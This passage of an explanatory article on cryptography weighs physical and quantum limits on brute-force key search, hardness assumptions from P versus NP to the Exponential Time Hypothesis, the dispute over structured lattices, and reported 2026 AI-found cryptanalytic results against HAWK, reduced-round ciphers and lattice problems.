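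But testing a key takes much more than one bit operation. If each test erased 10,000 bits, the cold computer would need about 24,000 terawatt-hours, most of the electricity the world produces in a year. At room temperature, it would need 111 times as much.

Today's chips also use far more energy than the physical minimum. Suppose a key trial takes 10 trillionths of a joule, roughly what efficient Bitcoin machines use per calculation. The Landauer minimum for erasing 10,000 bits at room temperature is about 350,000 times lower, so better chips could supply at most 18 more doublings. Finishing in 2043 takes about 33. The other 15 would have to come from extra power, about 20 times all the energy humanity now uses, and an attacker who could build that supply in 17 years would be unlikely to use it on one patient's test results.

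The claim that nobody will find an ideal cipher's 128-bit key by trial before 2047 therefore holds by a wide margin. But the figures assume room temperature and chips that erase bits, so they don't follow from the laws of nature alone.

The same arithmetic rules out counting through all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key. At 2.7 K, with one bit erased per step, the count would take about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun would need more than 10^20 years to radiate that much energy, and it will last only about 10^10 years.

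A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by working in reversible steps, which erase nothing. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation this way. Even the counter could work this way, because adding 1 is reversible. In principle such a computer could use arbitrarily little energy, although in practice every computer gives off some heat.

Reversible computers still have a speed limit. Hans Bremermann was among the first to study how energy limits the rate of computation, but critics later found fault with his reasoning. Lloyd uses a newer theorem, which says that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that turned its entire mass into energy could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

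That computer would count to 2^128 in less than a trillionth of a second, so the speed limit is far too high to protect a 128-bit key. Counting to 2^256 would take it about 7 billion billion years. The computer would also be a plasma at a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that even with one error in every 10^10 operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun.

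All these numbers are for finding one particular key. An attacker who only needs to read one of a trillion messages might test each key against all of them at once, which could save up to 40 bits of work. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* notes that good protocols already guard against this. TLS, which protects web traffic, mixes a changing number into each encryption, so an attacker can't use one trial to test a key against many messages.

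### Quantum search

Quantum computers can search in fewer steps, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. If there are four possible keys and one is right, the quantum computer holds all four at once, each with a number called an amplitude. The chance of reading out a key is the square of its amplitude. Each amplitude starts at 1/2, so each key starts with a chance of 1/4.

1. A circuit that runs the cipher recognises the right key and flips the sign of its amplitude. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and their average is 1/4.
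2. The computer replaces each amplitude a by twice the average minus a. The wrong keys go to 0 and the right key goes to 1.

With four keys, one round finds the right key with certainty. With N keys, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, so the search takes about (π/4) × √N rounds. Further rounds shrink the amplitude again. For a 128-bit key, √N is 2^64, which is why people often say that quantum computers halve the length of a key.

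Halving the exponent is also the best anyone can do. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1997) proves that no quantum algorithm has a better chance than Grover's of finding the key after the same number of rounds, so an AI system cannot discover one that does.

In practice Grover's algorithm cuts a key's effective length by much less than half, because its rounds have to run one after another. Running 2^64 rounds would take about 100 million years on an error-corrected quantum computer that performs a million steps a second, using the best circuit for AES that Valsorda could find. The attacker therefore has to divide the keys among many machines. Dividing them among 65,536 ordinary computers makes the search 65,536 times as fast, but with Grover's algorithm the same number of quantum computers makes it only 256 times as fast, because each machine's time grows with the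 square root of its share. Zalka proved that no other way of sharing the work is better.

Valsorda calculates that breaking one AES-128 key within a decade would take about 140 trillion quantum computers. In *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery* (2024), written at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Sarah D. and Peter C. also count the work of correcting errors. They point out that a half-finished run can't be saved and resumed, so the search starts again if the machine loses its quantum state. The last column below gives their totals for runs of just under two years, in error-correction cycles summed over all the machines.

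| Key length | Ordinary search, keys to try | Grover on one machine, approximate rounds | Grover on many machines, total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 | 2^120.9 |
| 192 bits | 2^192 | 2^96 | 2^185.2 |
| 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 | 2^249.8 |

Cycles and key trials are different units, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but even a rough comparison shows that most of the quantum advantage has gone.

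AI could improve some of the inputs, such as the circuit for AES. Valsorda reports that better circuits cut the work needed for an attack by 7.5 bits between 2015 and 2025, and he attributes 17 of the remaining 104.5 bits in his own estimate to the circuit. A better circuit could save more than that, because a shallower circuit also reduces the number of machines needed. With this included, the circuit accounts for about 25 bits, so even an impossible circuit with one step and one qubit would leave about 2^79 work.

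Faster quantum hardware would help the attacker more. Each time the speed doubles, every machine can do twice as many rounds before the deadline, so the attacker needs a quarter as many machines. Twenty doublings would reduce Valsorda's 140 trillion machines to about 130. But each step would then have to take a trillionth of a second. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, and an error-corrected step involves signals to and from hundreds of physical qubits. Sarah D. and Peter C. took 200 billionths of a second as a plausible time for one cycle of error correction, and noted that experiments were at least ten times slower.

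Searching for only part of the key does not avoid the problem. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) tested a faster method for partial searches and found that a straightforward parallel version did no better than existing parallel versions of Grover's algorithm.

The standards bodies reach much the same conclusion. ETSI's *Impact of Quantum Computing on Symmetric Cryptography* (2025) recommends concentrating on replacing public-key methods, which a different quantum algorithm, Shor's, breaks with far less computation. It cites an earlier ETSI estimate that 256-bit ciphers will stay secure until at least 2050, even against an attacker who spends a fraction of a country's GDP. Valsorda goes further and argues against moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys to guard against quantum computers, because the effort would delay more urgent work. He is persuasive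 about quantum computers, but a clinic that wants protection against decades of unexpected growth in ordinary hardware has a better reason to choose the longer key.

### A real cipher is not a black box

Everything since the one-time authentication tags is about exhaustive search. Zalka's proof applies to a black box, where the searcher can test keys but cannot examine how the function works. He says that analysing how a function works often leads to the answer quickly. AES is a published design, so his proof does not rule out a faster attack based on analysing it.

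Valsorda quotes NIST's forecast that AES-128 will remain secure for decades, which depends on the same condition, that nobody finds a new weakness in AES. A shortcut that removed 40 bits of security would do more damage than all of the accelerating attacker's doublings combined, without any new chips or power stations. The claim that AES behaves like an ideal cipher is a hardness assumption, and neither counting nor physics can prove it.

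## Judging whether a cipher's mathematical problem is hard

A public key determines the secret key that goes with it, unlike a one-time pad's ciphertext, which does not determine the message. When the clinic uses public-key cryptography to send the patient an AES key, its only protection is the difficulty of calculating the secret key from the public key.

### One-way functions, trapdoors and P versus NP

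Multiplying two large primes is the usual example of a one-way function. A phone can multiply two 460-digit primes in well under a second, and no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a human lifetime.

If encryption used only a one-way function, neither the attacker nor the patient could decrypt the message. Public-key encryption therefore also needs a trapdoor, which is information that lets whoever holds it reverse the function easily. In RSA, the public key consists of N, the product of two primes, and an exponent e. The sender encrypts a number x by computing x^e and keeping the remainder after division by N. For example, the primes 3 and 11 give N = 33, and e can be 3. To encrypt 5, the sender computes 5^3 = 125 and keeps the remainder, 26. Anyone who knows the primes can work out that the exponent 7 reverses this, because 3 × 7 is one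 more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Dividing 26^7 by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original number.

The problem must also be hard on average. The patient's device picks its primes at random, and the existence of some unbreakable keys doesn't protect her if hers is probably breakable. Complexity theorists mostly study the worst case, and call a problem hard if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, however rare. Half of all whole numbers are even and so have an obvious factor of 2, and RSA works only because its users avoid numbers that are easy to factor.

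The P versus NP question is about worst-case hardness. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* informally describes the question as whether trying possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do. Public-key cryptography needs P ≠ NP, because anyone can check a guessed secret key against the public key, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can find every secret key.

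P ≠ NP isn't enough to make a cipher's problem hard. It would guarantee that some problems have hard inputs, but those inputs might be rare, or nobody might know how to produce one together with its answer, as a device does when it makes a key pair. Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP, since nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. P = NP, in turn, would not necessarily break ciphers at real key sizes, because, as Knodel points out, the damage would depend on how efficient the algorithm was. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would need 2^700 steps at n = 128.

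### Five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. Nobody has proved which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | What the clinic could use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, with practical algorithms | One-time pads and one-time authentication tags |
| Heuristica | Hard inputs exist, but almost never turn up | The same |
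| Pessiland | Hard inputs are common, but nobody can produce them with their answers, so there are no one-way functions | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Also secret-key ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Everything it uses now |

A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA but would not by itself take us out of Cryptomania, because public-key encryption based on lattices might still be secure. To show that we live in Minicrypt, somebody would have to rule out every possible public-key scheme. But if AI systems broke the known schemes faster than people could find new ones, the clinic would have to act as if we lived in Minicrypt. It could still sign documents, since cryptographers know how to build signatures from any one-way function. It could also still encrypt with AES, but it would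 have to give each patient a key in person.

Hash functions, which scramble data of any length into a short fingerprint, can't fill that gap. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin noted in October 2026, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, that long-standing results rule out building public-key encryption from hashes alone. These results apply to constructions that treat the hash as a black box. Two strangers who use a black-box hash to agree on a key can make an eavesdropper's work at most the square of their own. To force the eavesdropper to do 2^128 steps, the clinic and the patient would each have to do about 2^64 steps for every key.

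### What a security reduction proves

Cryptographers connect a scheme to a mathematical problem by a reduction. They suppose that some program breaks the scheme, then write a second program that uses the first to solve the problem. The second program takes an instance of the problem, encodes it as a public key and a ciphertext, gives these to the first program and converts its answer into a solution. If the problem is hard, the first program can't exist.

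However, the conversion may take a lot of computation. If it has to run the attack 2^40 times to solve the problem once, and the problem takes 2^128 steps, the reduction proves only that an attack on the scheme takes at least 2^88 steps. Cryptographers call such a reduction loose, or non-tight.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein collects examples in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. He mainly criticizes ML-KEM, the US standard for key agreement designed to resist quantum computers. The designers of ML-KEM, originally called Kyber, admit that their reduction is non-tight but don't say how many bits of security it loses. The gap may be harmless, but Bernstein showed that a similar one in another lattice scheme, FrodoKEM, was not. If people sent 2^40 ciphertexts (about a trillion) to one public key of FrodoKEM's smallest version, a large attack that is feasible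 today would decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's designers have since revised the scheme.

A reduction may also apply only to keys much larger than the ones in use. Lattice schemes are known for their worst-case-to-average-case reductions, which show that anyone who can break random keys can also solve the hardest cases of some lattice problem. That would supply the average-case hardness that P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee. But ML-KEM's lattices have at most 1,024 dimensions, and Bernstein reports that the most careful complete proof, published in 2023 for a simpler scheme, doesn't work even at 10,000 dimensions.

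### Elliptic curves and the generic-group bound

Most encrypted web connections are set up using elliptic-curve cryptography, either alone or together with lattice-based cryptography. It uses points on a curve, which anyone can add together to get another point. The secret key is a number s, and the public key is sG, the point reached by adding together s copies of a fixed public point G. Shortcuts make sG quick to compute even when s has 256 bits. Finding s from sG is the discrete logarithm problem.

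Here average-case hardness follows easily from worst-case hardness. To find s for a particular difficult point sG, one can choose a random number r and add rG. The result is a uniformly random point, so a method that works on random points finds s + r, and subtracting r gives s. The difficult point is therefore no harder than a random one, and this holds at the exact key size in use.

A proof sets a minimum time for any generic attack, meaning one that only adds and compares points. After m additions, the attacker holds about m points, each of the form (a + bs)G with a and b known. A pair of these points helps the attacker only if the two are equal, which gives an equation to solve for s. Each pair is equal for at most one value of s. Since m points make about m²/2 pairs, the chance of success among 2^256 possible secrets is at most about m²/2^257. The attacker therefore needs about 2^128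 additions for an even chance, and known methods come close to that.

This bound holds unconditionally for generic attacks on ordinary computers, and it leaves the same margin as a 128-bit AES key. The bound does not apply to Shor's quantum algorithm, which performs additions on many points in superposition.

But points on a real curve have coordinates, and some curves have extra structure. BN254, a curve popular in cryptocurrency software, has a pairing, which maps its points into a different number system where better attacks exist. The generic bound would give BN254 about 127 bits of security. Buterin puts the actual figure at about 78 even before any new attack, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026), so by his figure the extra structure reduces security by about 49 bits.

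### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, and each condition mentions at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every condition. For example, making x and z true satisfies both "x or y or not z" and "not x or z or w".

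Trying every assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT formula takes 2^n steps. Before October, the best algorithm needed about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that such improvements have a limit. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might have lowered the 0.386 to 0.1, but not below c.

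A 2^o(n) algorithm gets below every such constant. The notation means that the exponent, divided by n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. For example, 2^√n is of this kind and 2^(n/100) is not. OpenAI released such an algorithm on October 26, and Anthropic released another within hours. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had found their proofs on October 16. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is more than the hypothesis ruled out, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

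2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n falls extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O-notation were 1, the exponent would be 0.75n for 2^64 variables and 0.5n for 2^256. It would not drop below the old exponent of 0.386n until about 2^560 variables, and the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

The slowness comes from the construction. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, where each node holds a table of numbers and every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. The number of solutions is a sum over all settings of those strings. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that nodes agree on their shared strings as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each extra level divides the exponent by about √2 but requires squaring the number of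 nodes, so halving the exponent takes K^4 nodes instead of K.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, even with his improvements, the algorithm is faster than older ones on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number that would fill a gigabyte if written in binary. He also proved that no algorithm with the same grid-like design can be faster than the older ones below about 2^6000 variables, going by the main term of its running time.

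### Which hardness results lost support

According to Geekweek, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most of them show that a fast algorithm for some other problem would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and conclude that the other problem has no fast algorithm. Some of those conclusions are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that have 2^o(n) algorithms as a result, including Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve SAT approaches 2^n as the number of variables per condition grows, is also false.

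Other conclusions have lost the argument that supported them but have not been disproved. When a problem also requires the chosen points to form a connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor cancels the new algorithm's savings. Nobody knows a 2^o(n) algorithm for such problems.

Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. It rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99), where the exponent is n raised to a fixed power below 1, and the new algorithm is too slow to contradict it. Many of the old results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out 2^o(√n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

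### Why the refutation breaks no cipher in use

The mathematician Ryan Williams, one of the experts who examined OpenAI's proof, asked the company early on whether the proof affected encryption. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

There is good reason to agree, because the security arguments for AES, RSA, elliptic curves and ML-KEM don't rely on the hypothesis, which concerns the worst case of a different problem. People have also used RSA for decades despite a known subexponential attack. That attack is the number field sieve, the best factoring method on ordinary computers, and as keys get longer its running time grows far more slowly than 2^o(n) requires.

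The new algorithms are also no help at the size of a real cipher. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need tens of thousands of variables because it must describe every intermediate step of the cipher. With 30,000 variables, an algorithm would need an exponent below 0.0043n, about a ninetieth of the old record, to be faster than trying all 2^128 keys.

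A month later, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This does not show that any cipher's problem is hard, and the theorem would still hold if a program could factor RSA keys in a second. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is computed by multiplying together one entry from each row, all in different columns, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The theorem shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. But an attacker's program can also inspect single bits and choose its next step accordingly. The permanent also has no trapdoor, and the theorem does not bound the computation needed for random inputs of a fixed size.

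### Ranking problems by their structure

Since nobody can prove that these problems are hard, cryptographers judge them partly by how much structure an attacker can use. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation argues in Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum researcher warns AI could break crypto encryption* (2026) that elliptic curves are especially exposed to AI mathematics because their algebra is so rich, while designers of hash functions try to leave as little algebra as possible. Extending his argument to the other families gives this order, from least structure to most:

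| Family | Structure an attacker can use | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions and secret-key ciphers | Little, by design | No |
| Unstructured lattices and codes | Linear equations with noise | Yes, with large keys |
| Structured lattices | The same equations, with repeating patterns | Yes, fairly compact |
| Factoring and elliptic curves | Rich algebra, which Shor's quantum algorithm exploits | Yes, most compact with curves |

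The order is a judgement, and it doesn't predict what will break next. Structure also makes trapdoors possible, so nobody can choose the top row for everything.

In the lattice rows, the public key consists of a random matrix A and a vector t = As + e, where s is secret and e is small random noise. Without the noise, anyone could find s by the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations. With the noise, each step of elimination adds errors together until they swamp the answer. Finding s despite the noise is called the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

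A matrix for 512 unknowns has 262,144 independent entries. Structured schemes build the matrix from blocks in which each column is the previous one shifted down a place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign reversed. One column therefore determines the whole block. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses four blocks of 256 columns each, so 1,024 numbers specify the whole matrix. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that this "module" form lies between plain LWE, where every block is a single number, and Ring-LWE, where one block fills the entire matrix.

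The blocks also reduce the data sent over the network. Setting up a key with the middle version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes, against 64 for a modern elliptic curve, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). FrodoKEM, which has no such blocks, needs roughly 19,000 bytes even in its smallest version. But patterns may also help attackers. In July 2026, an AI model used a hidden symmetry of the lattice to find a much better attack on the signature candidate HAWK, CyberScoop reports.

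Code-based schemes are harder to judge. Classic McEliece, the best known of them, disguises a highly structured error-correcting code as a random one. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), four cryptographers published a method in August 2026 that distinguishes the disguised code from a random one far faster than expected. The method shows that the disguise leaves some of the structure detectable, but it doesn't decrypt anything.

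Past progress in factoring offers a comparison for the bottom row. By Buterin's figures in CoinGape, RSA keys have had to grow from 64 bytes to nearly 400 because of it. He thinks AI could find an improvement of that size against lattices or elliptic curves within two years. This is a guess about a sudden jump, and no trend supports it or rules it out.

Elliptic curves may already have been weakened by an attack that exploits their structure. The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses, but did not say in what. Buterin relayed rumours that elliptic curves were the target, and wrote in a post on X quoted by The Block that the damage was "not laptop-attackable but also no longer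 128-bit". Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed this. If it is true of ordinary curves and ordinary computers, the generic-group bound implies that the attack uses the curves' own structure, and the bound would not limit how much further such an attack could go.

### The dispute over structured lattices

Structured lattices also face new attacks on ordinary computers. A review group of 21 independent cryptographers mentioned recent, slightly subexponential attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). "Slightly subexponential" describes how their running time grows as the lattice gets larger. If these attacks share the 3-SAT algorithm's enormous crossover point, they are useless at 1,024 dimensions, but that is an inference from 3-SAT, not a measurement against ML-KEM.

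Bernstein had objected to relying on ML-KEM alone well before this. When a defender wrote in June 2026 that no known attack on its module structure beat generic lattice attacks, Bernstein replied on the cr.yp.to blog that a paper from February had presented one that did, though it saved only a few bits. He also thinks the defender's claim leaves out most of the danger. Ring-LWE's supporters once cited the hardness of problems on ideal lattices, the most structured kind, but a quantum algorithm has since broken an influential 2009 encryption system that used ideal lattices. Kyber's designers chose modules partly in response to such attacks, and Bernstein doubts that the attacks will stay confined to ideal lattices.

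He also objects that attacks on lattices of every kind keep improving. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional scheme would take about 2^150 operations. Many small improvements have since brought the scheme's strength far below that, and FrodoKEM uses at least 640 dimensions. Two more papers claimed speedups in late 2025. An auditor who counts only dramatic breaks would miss this gradual loss of security.

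The defence depends on what attackers can do at the sizes in use. Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend its November 2026 lattice attack, a quantum algorithm, to deployed schemes. *'A complete nothingburger'* (The Block, 2026) reports that Anthropic still counts ML-KEM and the related signature standard ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, although the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised it in unstructured ones. IT-Administrator reports that the review group found another reason for calm in ML-KEM's design. The algorithm gains its advantage as blocks get larger, but ML-KEM keeps its blocks at 256 columns and becomes stronger by adding more of them.

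For the next few years the defenders have the better case, because breaking elliptic curves or RSA would take a much smaller quantum computer than any known attack on ML-KEM needs. Bernstein's evidence matters more for a promise that runs to 2046. The review group advises users to choose the highest security level their application allows. ML-KEM's largest version is designed to match the strength of AES-256, compared with AES-128 for the smallest, and adds about 1,570 bytes to each key exchange. The extra margin would offset decades of papers that each remove a few bits of security, but it would not help much if somebody found a fast way to exploit the blocks themselves.

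## Reading the record of AI attacks on ciphers

An auditor who has ranked mathematical problems by their structure still needs to know how good AI systems already are at solving them. The evidence is a short list of results, most of which Anthropic has published since July 2026. People trained and directed the models that produced these results, so the list is evidence about the weak form of self-improvement. For each result, it helps to ask what the model attacked, what method it used, what the work cost and who has checked it. The target deserves the closest look, because several targets are weakened ciphers that nobody uses.

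### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its public key describes a disguised copy of a square grid in many dimensions. The secret key is, roughly, the rotation that undoes the disguise. Finding that rotation from the public key is called the lattice isomorphism problem.

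An automorphism of a lattice is a movement that puts every lattice point onto a lattice point, such as turning a grid of squared paper by 90 degrees. Every lattice has a trivial one, which swaps each point with its opposite. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a nontrivial automorphism of HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but they had not settled whether an attacker could do so.

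Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic attack. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's own prices. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on keeping track of ideas and choosing software libraries. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, while another worked out how to exploit it. After exchanging messages, both concluded that they had an attack.

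The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. For the versions meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) reports a drop from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the "block size", the dimension of the smaller lattices an attacker has to work through. The loss in bits is smaller, between 28% and 41% depending on the version.

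Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so HAWK-512 was still impractical to attack. But its designers had meant it to be at least as hard to break as AES-128. NIST estimates that breaking AES-128 takes about 2^143 logic gates, so HAWK-512 was now 35 bits short. Doubling the key size would have fixed this, but small keys were the main reason to use HAWK, and the designers withdrew it the next day.

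This result is easy to check because Anthropic released code that recovers HAWK-256 keys in a few hours, and anyone can run it on a freshly generated key.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied well-known tools more thoroughly than human experts had. That suggested that the model's originality was limited in July 2026, and that other recent schemes have similar weaknesses that a patient reader of the literature could find.

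### Shortened versions of ciphers in use

AES scrambles a block of data by repeating an operation called a round, and AES-128 has ten rounds. Codebreakers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety the remaining rounds provide. Anthropic's second result of July 2026 was an attack on a seven-round version.

The attacker in this case can have any message encrypted under the secret key and see the result. The method is called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker computes a large table of intermediate values in advance and then looks up values computed from the ciphertexts. In earlier versions, one stage required a separate lookup for each of the 256 possible values of an unknown byte. Claude devised a fingerprint that doesn't depend on that byte's value, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further optimizations the attack was 200 to 800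 times faster than the previous best, a gain of 8 to 10 bits.

The attack still needs about 2^89 cipher operations and 2^105 chosen messages. A machine that encrypted a billion blocks a second would need about 1.3 million billion years to encrypt the messages. The owner of the key has to encrypt them, so an attacker who doubled in speed every month would get them no sooner. Green pointed out that the improvement was calculated on paper, because nobody can run either the old attack or the new one to compare their times.

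Anthropic's less finished results include a much larger drop in the data and work an attack needs. LEA, an international standard cipher for small, cheap devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover, or how the attack extends to a 14th round. Claude also made it practical to attack six rounds of Serpent, the runner-up to AES in the 1990s competition.

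| Target | Best attack before | Claude's attack | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge size) | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | Run it |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | Estimate, based on the same method |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | About 2^97 to 2^99 operations | About 2^89 operations, 2^105 chosen messages | Read the analysis |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour | Run it |
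| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 message pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical | Run it |

None of these results applies to a full cipher in use, but they do fit the prediction in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* that AI will do the most damage where human codebreakers have looked least. The attack on seven-round AES, the most heavily studied block cipher, improved on the best attack of 2013 by 8 to 10 bits. For 13-round LEA, which has been studied far less, the number of messages an attacker needs fell by a factor of more than 2^68.

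Anyone can also check the RSA factoring records of 2026 by multiplying the factors together. RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits, was factored first, and RSA-896, with 896 bits, followed 16 days later with Claude's help. Real keys are much longer. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 2^35 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 3,072-bit key takes about 2^57 times as much. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out some slowly changing terms. Faster computers won't close a gap of that size soon, but a better factoring method could.

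### The lattice papers of November 30

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic showed several cryptographers results about lattices that an unreleased Claude model had found. Anthropic published four papers on November 30, and the outside experts, by then organised as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment the same day. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Anthropic also published a version of the main claims for the proof checker Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

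Two numbers describe the size of a structured lattice. The ring degree n is the number of columns in each repeating block, and the rank k is the number of blocks along one side of the matrix. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the time is n^O(log n), which cryptographers call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The table compares it with an attack whose exponent is proportional to n, with constants chosen so that both start at 2^64.

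| Ring degree n | Quasi-polynomial attack | Exponential attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^81 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^256 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^1024 |

A designer who enlarged the blocks to gain security would therefore gain much less than expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and add blocks, which raises k and increases the exponent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had seen little more than the main paper's title when he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that the problems behind these standards could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although he saw no imminent danger. After the paper came out, he added that the amount of computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*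 (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the addition.

The review group, with AI models helping it to optimise the attack, estimated how many quantum operations the attack would need at the sizes used in practice. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit of about 2^169 operations a second, would take about 2^831 seconds to perform 2^1000 operations. The universe is about 2^59 seconds old.

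NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported the figure as a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The group's statement is about operations, and a machine with few qubits can perform a great many operations if it runs for long enough. The attack is infeasible today on either reading, but anyone tracking later improvements needs the right unit.

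The group's figure also shows roughly how much the attack would need to improve. With n at 256, n^(log n) is only 2^64. The rank and the hidden constants must multiply that exponent by more than 15 to bring the attack past 2^1000 operations, and that factor would have to fall below 2 for the attack to take under 2^128. The group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

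FN-DSA, another related signature scheme, does grow by making its blocks bigger, using degrees of 512 and 1,024 for its two sizes. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits counts both degrees as much too small for the attack (Ryan, 2026). But if the attack improves, though not at high ranks, FN-DSA would seem more exposed than ML-KEM.

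Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The review group treated the second failure as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

### What lies behind the NSA notice

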